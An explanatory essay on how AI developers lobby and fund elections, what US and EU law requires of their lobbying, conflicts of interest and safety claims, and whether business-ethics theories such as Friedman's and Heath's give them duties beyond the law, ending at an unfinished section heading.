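# Ethical standards beyond the law for AI developers' lobbying, conflicts of interest and public safety claims

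## How AI developers influence government, and where the law stops

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's xAI). Like other large companies, they try to shape the laws that will govern them, hold financial interests that can bias their judgement, and tell the public how safe their products are. Much of this conduct is lawful, or is in areas where the law is new, vague or absent. Business ethicists have long debated whether a company owes the public more than obedience to the law. A beyond-compliance duty is a duty to do, or refrain from doing, something the law leaves the company free to decide. Any argument about such duties has to start from what AI developers do and what the law already requires of them.

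### Direct lobbying and trade associations

Lobbying is trying to influence what legislators or officials decide, directly or through others. In direct lobbying, a company sends its own staff or a hired firm to meet legislators, their aides and agency officials, explain how a bill would affect the company, and often propose wording. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current US Congress, about half of which aim to reduce harms from the technology. Companies also lobby agencies because they award contracts and grant approvals.

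The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed lobbying disclosures for the third quarter of 2026. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying that quarter, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Since the start of 2024, the three have spent about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company.

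The growth in lobbying spending comes from the younger companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same period, much as in earlier years. The second quarter was a record for OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent $3.17 million between them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

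These sums are small by Washington's standards. All reported federal lobbying came to $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, so $7.5 million a quarter would be well under one percent of the total. The sums can also include lobbying on other issues, because a company reports one figure for all its lobbying and does not split it by issue. Google's total covers competition law and advertising as well as AI. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. That count is now old, and it includes lobbyists for banks, hospitals and universities as well as for AI developers.

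Companies also lobby through trade associations, which firms in an industry fund to speak for them jointly. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. An association files lobbying reports under its own name, so a member can fund lobbying for a position without publicly supporting it.

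### Money for elections

US federal law bars corporations from giving money to federal candidates' campaigns and caps what individuals may give. Super PACs and dark money groups can take in far more. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. Dark money groups, most of which are nonprofits, spend on politics without naming their donors. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit, not the people who supplied the money.

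OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center is an advocacy group that wants to overturn the legal framework for unlimited election spending, and its report argues for that cause. Its figure measures donations rather than election spending. It probably includes money that Anthropic gave to a nonprofit on the condition, reported in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), that none of it go to elections.

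Counts of what the super PACs spent on races are lower. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A tracker by the publication Transformer lists $72.3 million as of 6 November.

The method comes from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake built a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured rules it opposed, and gave to friendly candidates in both parties. A fund of that size can influence even legislators it never targets, because they know it exists. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a cheaper tactic used alongside this one, in which the PACs spend modest sums supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. This earns goodwill and improves the PACs' published win rate.

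The Campaign Legal Center reports that after the 2024 election, AI companies and executives joined other industries in giving millions of dollars to Donald Trump's inaugural committee. Federal law does not limit the size of these donations.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI industry's election money runs through two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

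Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override, or preempt, state AI laws. It argues that heavy rules entrench the biggest companies and help China. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave at least another $25 million, according to FEC records (cited in Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Press accounts often describe the network as OpenAI-backed (e.g. Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*), but the large gift on record came from the Brockmans personally. The network's arms are Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for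 Republicans.

Public First appeared some months later to counter it. This network wants binding safety rules for frontier AI companies, with support from both parties. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, according to Gage. The nonprofit need not name its donors, but Anthropic announced its support publicly. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side. Some of Anthropic's researchers gave too. The network has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In July 2026 Public First Action also launched a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public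 First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

Of the $72.3 million in election filings that Transformer counted, groups that want stronger AI rules spent $44.4 million and groups that want lighter ones spent $27.9 million. The first figure includes some groups with little or no developer money, among them Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions and individual tech workers. People who favour regulation often describe the contest as one-sided, which these figures do not support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

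### How their candidates fared

The most expensive race was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation into the seat.

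Leading the Future became more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Gage lists three competitive races that it entered, and its candidates lost all three: Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint for the House in Montana and Laurie Buckhout for the House in North Carolina. It spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other, with estimates running from $3.2 million to $4.8 million depending on who counted and from which records. The winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent and says it is looking to 2028.

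The Democrats Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law as a state senator, but the only Republican it backed who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Two smaller groups that oppose the industry's political power, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost.

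The evidence does not support reading these results as a verdict on AI money. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Both networks backed Republicans who lost, and most of the ten defeated targets were Republicans. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that larger shares named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. They conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Local votes on data centres are better evidence of feeling about the industry because they were directly about the industry, and voters went against it in 40 of 41 measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics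 was clearly not working.

### The law on lobbying and election spending

American law regulates lobbying mainly by requiring disclosure. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and companies that employ their own lobbyists, to register once their fees or spending pass a low threshold. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. Each quarter, the firm or company must report who lobbied, for whom, and on which issues and bills, along with the chambers or agencies they contacted and the approximate cost.

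Filings under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act can show that an AI developer lobbied on a safety bill, but the developer does not have to report which legislators its lobbyists met, what they asked for, or whether the company supported or opposed the bill. The Act does not cover campaigns that urge the public to write to Congress.

The Constitution limits how much further Congress could restrict lobbying. The First Amendment protects the right of companies, as well as individuals, to petition the government. In the Noerr case of 1961, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not prohibit companies from campaigning together for a law, even if they want it because it would hurt their competitors. So an AI developer may lobby for rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

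Election spending has similar protection. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that corporations may spend their own money to support or oppose candidates, as long as they act independently of the candidates. The majority reasoned that independent spending does not lead to corruption, because it is not part of a bargain with the candidate. A federal appeals court then applied that reasoning to groups that only spend independently and removed the limits on contributions to them, which gave rise to super PACs. Bribery remains a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove that someone gave or offered something of value in return for an official act, so a donor who spends millions merely hoping that the winner will remember it commits no offence.

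Campaign finance law now mostly polices disclosure and coordination, and AI money has already raised a dispute about disclosure. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not respond to a request for comment from Sledge's outlet, The Intercept.

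The European Union relies on a transparency register shared by its Parliament, Council and Commission. Lobbyists must register before certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner. They declare whom they represent, which EU proposals they follow and roughly what they spend, and they accept a code of conduct. The main penalty for breaking the code is removal from the register, which bars the lobbyist from those activities.

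Much conduct that people dislike passes all these tests. In the 2026 campaign, AI super PACs ran ads praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. They also ran ads promoting Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found both messages among more than 300 online video campaigns. No law requires political spenders to believe their own ads, or to tell voters in Utah what they are telling voters in Texas.

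### The law on conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest arises when someone trusted to exercise judgement for others has another interest that tends to distort that judgement. The law restricts such conflicts only in certain roles, and most of its rules bind public officials and company directors.

Officials in the US executive branch face the strictest rule. It is a crime for them to take part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. That law does not cover members of Congress, who must disclose their stock trades and may not trade on confidential information they get through their office. But they may own shares in an industry and vote on bills about it, because by long custom members may vote despite a financial interest they share with a whole class of investors.

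Directors and senior officers owe a duty of loyalty to their company and its shareholders, so they may not use their position to enrich themselves at the company's expense. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, a director who stands on both sides of a deal can usually protect it from legal challenge by disclosing the interest and getting the approval of disinterested directors or of the shareholders. An executive who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, and whose shares will gain if it comes out on time, does not breach the duty merely by having that interest, because the shareholders want the gain too. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce that duty.

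Members of Congress can lawfully vote on whether and how to regulate companies in which they invest, which troubles people. One in five members, 105 in all, have household investments in AI companies or firms that build AI infrastructure, according to an analysis by the news outlet Sludge that Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) reported. The number does not show that anyone's vote changed, and many such holdings are presumably a small part of a family's savings.

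### The law on public statements

No general law requires companies to tell the public the truth. There are laws that protect particular listeners, chiefly customers and investors.

The Federal Trade Commission Act protects customers by banning deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. EU consumer law has a comparable ban on misleading commercial practices.

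US securities law protects investors by forbidding false statements and misleading half-truths about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The accuser must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The rule covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. It will matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic as they move towards stock market listings, because listed companies must make regular disclosures and many more people can sue over them.

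Consumer law and securities law both cover safety claims, meaning public statements about how dangerous a system is, how its maker tested it or how its maker controls the risks. But a false safety claim breaks consumer law only if it bears on a purchase, and securities law only if it bears on an investment, and the people a dangerous system might hurt need not be customers or investors. A chief executive's essay about the risks of AI, or a warning that a bill would ruin the industry, usually counts as a contribution to public debate, which the First Amendment protects far more strongly than advertising. California has gone further than most jurisdictions by prohibiting large AI developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

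Vague claims are also hard to challenge in court. American courts treat broad self-praise as "puffery", talk that no reasonable person would rely on as a statement of fact. An AI developer might announce that safety is its highest priority and, in the same month, move half its safety researchers to product work. If the company gave no figure, described no test and made no specific promise, a court would probably find nothing in the announcement that anyone could prove false.

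## Whether a company owes the public more than obeying the law

Suppose an AI developer sells a model that writes software. Weeks after the release, its testers find that on long tasks the model sometimes writes log-in code with a flaw that would let an outsider read everything the finished program stores. One customer uses the model to build booking systems for medical clinics, so many of the people at risk are patients who have never dealt with the developer. Nobody outside the company has noticed the flaw, and fixing it will take four months. Some jurisdictions require developers to report certain severe incidents, but the company's lawyers correctly conclude that no law or contract requires it to report this flaw or to stop selling the model.

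Most people would probably think the developer should tell someone. It is harder to say where such a duty would come from and how much it would cover.

### Duty, charity, prudence and public relations

Companies do many things that the law does not require, and most of them are not beyond-compliance duties. If the developer gives free subscriptions to schools, that is charity. It is a good thing to do, but the developer does not wrong a school by giving it nothing. The economist Milton Friedman opposed all corporate charity, including gifts to universities, because he thought shareholders should decide for themselves how to give away their money. Someone could agree with Friedman about gifts and still think that the developer must report the flaw, because it created the risk to patients and knows about it.

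The developer may instead report the flaw out of prudence, because it expects an employee to leak the finding and thinks early disclosure will do it less harm than a scandal. Unlike a duty to report, this reason would disappear if the finding were almost certain to stay secret.

Public relations is about how a company looks, and a blog post about its commitment to security that doesn't mention a security hole might serve that purpose very well. In practice this motive mixes with others, and an outsider can rarely tell from a single disclosure why the company made it. The motive is clearer when disclosure costs the company money and nobody would otherwise have found out.

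### Friedman's rules of the game

Friedman (1962) makes the best-known case against companies having duties beyond obeying the law. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, he argues that a business's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the "rules of the game". He leaves it to "the rest of us" to set up a legal framework in which people who pursue their own interests end up serving everyone else's.

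Friedman's two main reasons were that managers do not know what the social interest is and that nobody has authorised them to decide it. Using inflation as an example, he argued that if every company held its prices down out of social duty while the money supply grew, shortages would follow and the government would soon have to ration goods. He also cited April 1962, when U.S. Steel cancelled a price rise after President Kennedy attacked it in public and officials threatened reprisals. He concluded that if people come to treat the price of steel as a public decision, the government will not leave it to private managers for long.

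The passage from Friedman that people often quote as if it made anything legal acceptable also requires companies to compete "without deception or fraud". His 1970 essay on the subject adds that they must follow the rules "embodied in ethical custom". Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, criticises this phrase as ad hoc because Friedman never explains why those customs bind a company.

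The ban on deception already goes further than American law, because it also protects people who are neither customers nor investors. If the developer falsely told a journalist that it knew of no serious flaws in its model, it would be deceiving the public, even if no one bought a subscription as a result. Silence is a harder case, and Friedman's formula does not settle it. A customer might reasonably but wrongly assume that the seller knows of no serious flaw, and the seller could correct that mistake with one email.

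### Carr's defence of bluffing

Albert Carr took a more permissive line in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He compared business to poker, which has its own ethics: nobody thinks worse of players for bluffing, as long as they keep to the rules. For Carr, the rules of business are the law. He wrote that most executives sometimes feel almost compelled to deceive, by making misstatements, concealing relevant facts or exaggerating, and that those who refuse are "ignoring opportunities permitted under the rules". In one of his examples, a salesman gives money to a politician he does not support, because a client who provides nearly half his business supports that politician. Carr also thought that some companies adopt codes of ethics as a bluff, to keep regulation away.

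Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, rejects the comparison between business and poker. A poker player wins what the others lose, whereas a seller and a buyer normally both expect to gain. Bargaining also does not require deceit. A buyer who keeps quiet about the most she would pay deceives nobody, because the seller has no right to know. Kirkpatrick adds that law and morality overlap but are not the same. Adultery, for instance, is legal, but most ethical theories condemn it because it involves deception.

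The comparison with poker also fails because poker players know that the others are hiding their cards and have chosen to play, whereas the clinics' patients have not agreed to be deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes a narrower permission to bluff, defended by the philosopher Thomas Carson. A negotiator may misstate her position if she has good reason to think that the other side is misstating theirs, because honesty would put her at a serious disadvantage. That might justify some hard bargaining between the developer and a chip supplier, but it doesn't excuse hiding a danger from people who haven't lied to the developer. Carson separately holds that sellers owe their customers safety warnings.

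### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath agrees with Friedman that companies should seek profit and need not manage society. In his market failures approach, Heath first asks why seeking profit is acceptable at all, since ordinary morality would condemn much of what companies do to each other. A petrol station that cuts its prices may ruin the station across the road, yet nobody expects the owner to ask first how he would like the same done to him. The example is from Heath's 2014 book, as reported in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

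Heath answers that competition for profit benefits people generally. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a market under certain ideal conditions reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no change could benefit anyone without harming someone else. Heath bases the moral justification of the profit motive on this theorem, so the justification holds only when the theorem's conditions are met. Buyers and sellers must have full information, no firm may be powerful enough to set prices, newcomers must be free to enter the market, and nobody may push costs onto outsiders without paying for them.

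When one of these conditions does not hold, economists call it a market failure, and a company can then make money without benefiting anyone else. In an invented example, the software firm pays $80,000 a year for its subscription to the flawed model, which costs the developer $70,000 to provide. A sound model would be worth $100,000 to the firm, but this one is worth only $60,000 because of the hole and the likely cost of repairs and break-ins. If the firm knew this, it would pay no more than $60,000, which would not cover the developer's costs, so there would be no sale. Because the firm does not know, it buys. The developer gains $10,000 and the firm loses $20,000, a combined loss of $10,000. If the patients' expected losses come to another $15,000, the sale leaves society $25,000 poorer.

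Governments can prohibit some of this conduct, and Heath wants them to. But he calls the law "a somewhat blunt instrument", because regulators lack information and enforcement is expensive. So companies should also refrain from exploiting the failures that the law has not corrected. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein, 2016) describes this roughly as a duty to behave as if an ideal set of regulations were already in force. An ideal regulator would presumably make the developer warn its customers, because the missing information leads to bad purchases and puts the patients at risk. The developer should therefore warn them even if the law doesn't require it.

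Managers have at least two reasons to hold back before a regulator makes them. As Bennett explains, if they treat every legal penalty as one more expense to weigh against profit, the state has to spend far more on monitoring and enforcement than it would if they held back voluntarily. In addition, a company that defends its pursuit of profit by pointing to the benefits of markets cannot consistently defend profits it makes only because the market has failed.

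On this basis, Heath argues that firms should reduce gaps in information, minimise the harm they cause to outsiders and avoid erecting barriers to new competitors. They should not seek tariffs or oppose regulation that corrects market failures, which limits what they may lobby for. Heath first addressed these duties to professional managers. In a review of his 2023 book, *Ethics for Capitalists*, Mejia and Mass report that he now extends them to anyone who acts in a capitalist economy, which would include a developer's investors.

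The approach does not explain well why a manager would care. The Notre Dame reviewer asks why a company should give up lawful profit for the sake of efficiency. One reply is that managers have a professional duty not to undermine the market that gives them their role, but von Kriegstein finds this inadequate. The objection is partly about motivation, and a duty can exist even if few people feel moved by it. Still, market inefficiency is an odd explanation to give a patient whose medical records are on the internet, because it leaves out most of what is wrong.

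### Whether efficiency is enough

Critics have made this last point even about markets that work perfectly. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine a perfectly competitive market for apples. Ann, who has no savings, grows red apples, and Bob grows blue ones. When blue apples become fashionable, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann loses her income and starves, while Bob prospers. The situation is Pareto-efficient both before and after the change, so by that standard nothing has gone wrong. Heath can reply that the state should redistribute income to people like Ann. But then Bob may have to give up more than he gained, and it is no longer clear that markets benefit everyone, which was the justification for them.

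Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, accept that the economic case for markets is a moral one, because satisfying consumers' preferences is good. But they dispute Heath's reliance on efficiency alone. The Notre Dame reviewer suspects that Heath's theory already contains other values, since calling people better or worse off assumes something about what is good for them.

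These critics are probably right that efficiency is too thin a basis for the whole of business ethics. If the developer can repair only some customers' software this month, efficiency may not determine whether the clinics or the banks should come first. But someone who rejects Heath's theory completely still has good reason to think that the developer should warn its customers. Carson bases the duty to give safety warnings on the golden rule. Kantians object to deceiving people because it uses them as mere means. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out three views of manufacturers' duties on product safety, and even the least demanding requires them to disclose all of a product's risks accurately.

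### Imperfect markets

Heath's approach is harder to apply to real markets because they fail in several ways at once, and correcting only one failure may make the outcome worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best. Bennett's example is oil. The producers' cartel has kept the price too high, but buyers do not pay for the damage oil does to the climate, so in that respect the price is too low. If the producers had refused on principle to form a cartel, people would have burned more oil, and the result would probably have been worse.

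Heath replies that such cases are rare. Pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad, so he would start by assuming that they are. Bennett answers that the oil case involves both, in one of the world's largest industries.

The flawed model could be a case of this kind too. If a rival's model has a worse flaw that the rival has not found or admitted, customers may switch to it after the developer reports its own flaw, and end up less safe. But the developer would need evidence about the rival's model, and a company that assumes something so convenient without evidence is probably making excuses. The developer could also share its finding with the rival, which would reduce the danger. It may also lose sales if it alone reports a flaw, but that affects its incentives more than its obligations.

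Endörfer and Larue argue that in imperfect markets Heath's approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough. They imagine a factory that dumps waste in a river upstream of its customers. Some pollution may be efficient, because the same customers benefit from cheaper goods. To find the efficient amount, the factory would have to know how much pollution each customer would accept and at what price, which no real market reveals. Heath sometimes suggests a lower standard, which requires only that each exchange benefit both parties. A monopolist can meet that standard while overcharging everyone, because buyers would still rather have the product than go without.

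Much like the factory, an AI developer cannot work out the efficient number of faults in a model, since many customers would rather have a cheap model with a few faults than an expensive one with none. Endörfer and Larue propose that companies engage only in mutually beneficial exchanges, do not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and do not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm.

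This version suits AI better than Heath's original because the developer does not need to calculate an optimum. It knows about the hole and roughly who is exposed, and it can foresee what a thief would do with medical records. However, the amendment requires someone to decide which harms are significant, and that takes the kind of contestable moral judgement Heath hoped to avoid.

### The argument from gaps in the law

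The developer's most likely defence is that if the public wanted companies to report such flaws, its representatives would have passed a law. One can answer that defence without relying on Heath:

1. When conduct puts other people at serious risk, legal permission excuses it only if lawmakers had the information and the time to decide whether to allow it.
2. In AI, the developers hold much of the information, and the technology changes faster than legislatures act.
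3. Developers also help to write the law, so they share responsibility for what it leaves out.
4. So the absence of a law cannot by itself justify what a developer does.

The conclusion is only that the developer needs a better reason for keeping quiet than the lack of a law, not that it must report the flaw. It might have one, because publishing the details today would show attackers where to look. That risk is a good reason to warn the affected customers and a government security agency first and to publish once the fix is ready, but it doesn't justify telling nobody for four months.

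### When legal permission is an excuse

The argument is restricted to serious risk because legislatures have never considered most of what people do, and most of it needs no justification. Without the restriction, the argument would make nearly all of it suspect.

The usual presumption of a free society, that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, limits what the state may punish without settling what people owe each other. A man who sees that his neighbour's brakes have failed and says nothing may have committed no crime, but his neighbour would still have a grievance. A follower of Friedman might object that the argument, even so restricted, reverses this presumption, but the argument concerns what companies owe the public, not what the state may punish.

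Bennett gives a further reason not to treat the absence of a law as approval. Legislators write statutes rather than general guidance on ethical questions. They may dislike a practice and welcome voluntary restraint, but choose not to legislate because they expect a statute to meet resistance and do more harm than good.

A deliberate refusal to legislate is harder to judge. Suppose a legislature held hearings on this kind of flaw and then voted down a reporting rule. The developer could fairly claim that lawmakers had made a decision, but how far that excuses the company from reporting depends on their reasons. If they concluded that reports would mainly help attackers, the same reasoning applies to voluntary reports, and the developer has some right to rely on it. If they worried that paperwork would overburden small firms, their decision gives little excuse to a large company that already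 has the finding on file.

### What developers know and lawmakers do not

Lawmakers have paid some attention to AI. Members of Congress have introduced many bills on it, and California and New York have passed safety laws. Developers also don't know everything about their own products. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and they often find faults that its maker missed.

The developers' advantage is greatest where outsiders have no access, as with unreleased models, training data and internal test results. The hole in the log-in code is one such test result. Legislators cannot decide what to do about a flaw they have not been told about. Even when the information is public, they have little time to study it. Bennett describes legislatures as massively overburdened, with members who depend on their staff, parties and think tanks for expertise and leave many details to agencies.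 An agency can follow a fast-moving technology more closely than a legislature can, but only if it receives the information.

AI outpaces the law on many questions, but not all. A developer that wants to rely on the law's permission should have to show that lawmakers knew about the kind of risk in question, not just that they passed some law about AI.

The argument also applies to other industries whose companies know things that their regulators do not, such as drugs, chemicals and banking, so it does not unfairly single out AI. Anyone who accepts it should apply it to a chemical company that discovers an unregulated poison in its product.

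The law leaves larger gaps for some products than for others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, American safety standards are mandatory for medicines and voluntary for products such as trampolines and tents. A drug company can often say that a public body examined its test results before allowing the sale. A trampoline maker cannot, but anyone can see how a trampoline might hurt them. An American AI developer is usually in a weaker position than either, because no federal agency has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, and a clinic's patient cannot see how the model might hurt them.

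### Who helped to write the law

Friedman's own book supports the claim that companies share responsibility for gaps in the law. In a chapter on occupational licensing, he observes that the pressure to license a trade always comes from its own members, who claim to be protecting the public. Producers get their way, he argues, because they are more concentrated politically than consumers. He also writes that regulatory agencies often fall under the control of the companies they regulate. Friedman concluded that there should be less regulation. But if he was right about the politics, "the rest of us" do not write the rules of the game alone. Some companies help write them, and those companies can hardly cite the rules as an independent judgement on their conduct.

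But attempts to influence the law can fail, as Leading the Future's defeats in the 2026 elections show. Advising legislators is not wrong in itself, and they need help with technical questions. A company's responsibility for a gap in the law depends on what it did about that gap. A developer that successfully lobbied against a reporting rule cannot treat the rule's absence as other people's decision. One that argued for the rule and lost did not cause the gap, but it still knows about a flaw that lawmakers have never heard of.

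Companies that favour regulation should face the same test. Suppose a developer helped draft a safety law, including the threshold for reporting incidents, and later finds a flaw in its own system that falls just below that threshold. The developer should not treat the threshold as the public's considered view. If a company had no influence on the law, the argument has to rest on lawmakers' lack of information and time, but that is enough to support the conclusion.

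### Whether managers have a mandate

Friedman's objection about authority still needs an answer. In the 1970 essay, he wrote that a manager who pursues social purposes "becomes in effect a public employee", and that in a democracy such people should answer to voters. In 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies declared a commitment to all their stakeholders, including workers, suppliers and communities. *The Economist* raised a similar objection, warning in a passage Bennett quotes that a small number of unrepresentative business leaders would gain immense power to set goals for society.

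The objection is serious against some supposed duties. If the developer withheld a useful medical model because its managers thought society was not ready for it, they would be deciding for other people which risks were worth taking. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report the flaw, because the same unelected managers would also be making a decision about other people's risks if they kept quiet. Once they report the flaw, customers can decide whether to keep using the model, and officials and voters can decide whether to change the law. When managers can choose between duties, their lack of a mandate is a reason to prefer duties that inform the public over those that require managers to decide for it.

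The duty to report holds even though people disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, because all of them can use the evidence, including those who expect it to show that the risk is small. The disagreement does make it hard to say which flaws are serious enough to report. One engineer at the company may consider the hole in the log-in code a routine bug, while another thinks it a disaster. A company that announced every defect would make the important ones hard to notice. A workable threshold is whether the information would probably change what a reasonable customer or official did. The hole in the log-in code easily meets it, because the software firm would at least check its booking systems. Many flaws would be closer to the threshold, and managers would have to use their judgement.

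Bennett wants managers to take guidance from democratic sources when they exercise such judgement, starting with the spirit of existing laws. Legislators who require developers to report severe incidents probably want to hear about dangerous faults, even if the law's wording doesn't cover a particular fault. Laws carry the authority of a vote, but they rarely address the details of a company's problem. Public debate often does, although it never reaches a final decision and managers have to judge where opinion lies. Bennett concedes that money distorts public debate, which is a difficulty in AI because developers and their investors pay for part of that debate.

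*The Democratic Case Against Corporate Activism* (Arnold, 2025) develops the worry about democracy into a formal argument. Citizens should decide important matters of common concern together, through a process that gives each of them an equal say. A large company has far more money and a far bigger platform than any citizen, so the process is no longer equal when it campaigns on such a matter. Sometimes a company can also overturn the result. In 2015 Indiana passed a religious freedom law that critics saw as a licence to discriminate against gay people. About a week later, legislators announced a revision with corporate leaders standing behind them. Arnold objects to such campaigns regardless of which side they favour or how good the cause is.

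Arnold writes about companies that take sides in partisan disputes, and he sets aside less divisive forms of corporate responsibility. A developer that simply reports the flaw takes no side, and it gives citizens information they need to make up their own minds. If the developer then used the flaw to campaign for a licensing law that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow, Arnold's objection would apply in full.

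## When lawful lobbying is wrong

Suppose a legislator proposes requiring AI developers to report flaws like the one in the log-in code within 15 days of finding them. The developer that found the flaw opposes the rule and sends a lobbyist to meet the legislator. The meeting is legal, and so is most of what the lobbyist might say, though he may not offer her something in return for her vote. Whether he acts wrongly depends partly on how he tries to influence her and partly on what he wants her to do.

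### Informing, persuading, pressuring and misleading

The lobbyist informs the legislator if he gives her true and relevant facts that she can use whichever way she votes. He might tell her that engineers need about four months to fix a flaw of this kind, and that attackers read public incident reports. He persuades her if he argues from those facts to a conclusion, such as that reports should go to a security agency before anyone publishes them. She can check the argument, ask someone else about it and reject it without losing anything.

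A lobbyist pressures a legislator when he attaches a consequence to her vote that has no bearing on whether the rule is good. He might mention, for example, that a super PAC funded by the company's investors will be following the vote closely. He misleads her if he gives her a false belief, which he can do without lying. For instance, he might truthfully say, "No customer has ever complained to us about this," when no customer knows about the flaw.

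The same statement can inform, pressure or mislead a legislator, depending on the facts behind it. If the lobbyist says that the company would move a planned data centre to another state, he gives her useful information, provided the company has calculated the costs and the rule really would make the site too expensive. If the company would move only to punish her, he is pressuring her. If nobody at the company has any such plan, he is misleading her. Although the company can tell which of these he is doing, the legislator often cannot.

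Misleading a legislator is the easiest of these practices to condemn. She decides on behalf of the people who will bear the risk, and whoever deceives her takes control of that decision without her knowledge. Pressure is harder to judge because legislators are supposed to feel some of it. Voters also pressure her when they threaten to vote against her, and elections exist partly to make that threat credible. Anyone who objects to pressure from companies has to explain how a company's money differs from a citizen's vote.

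### Regulatory capture

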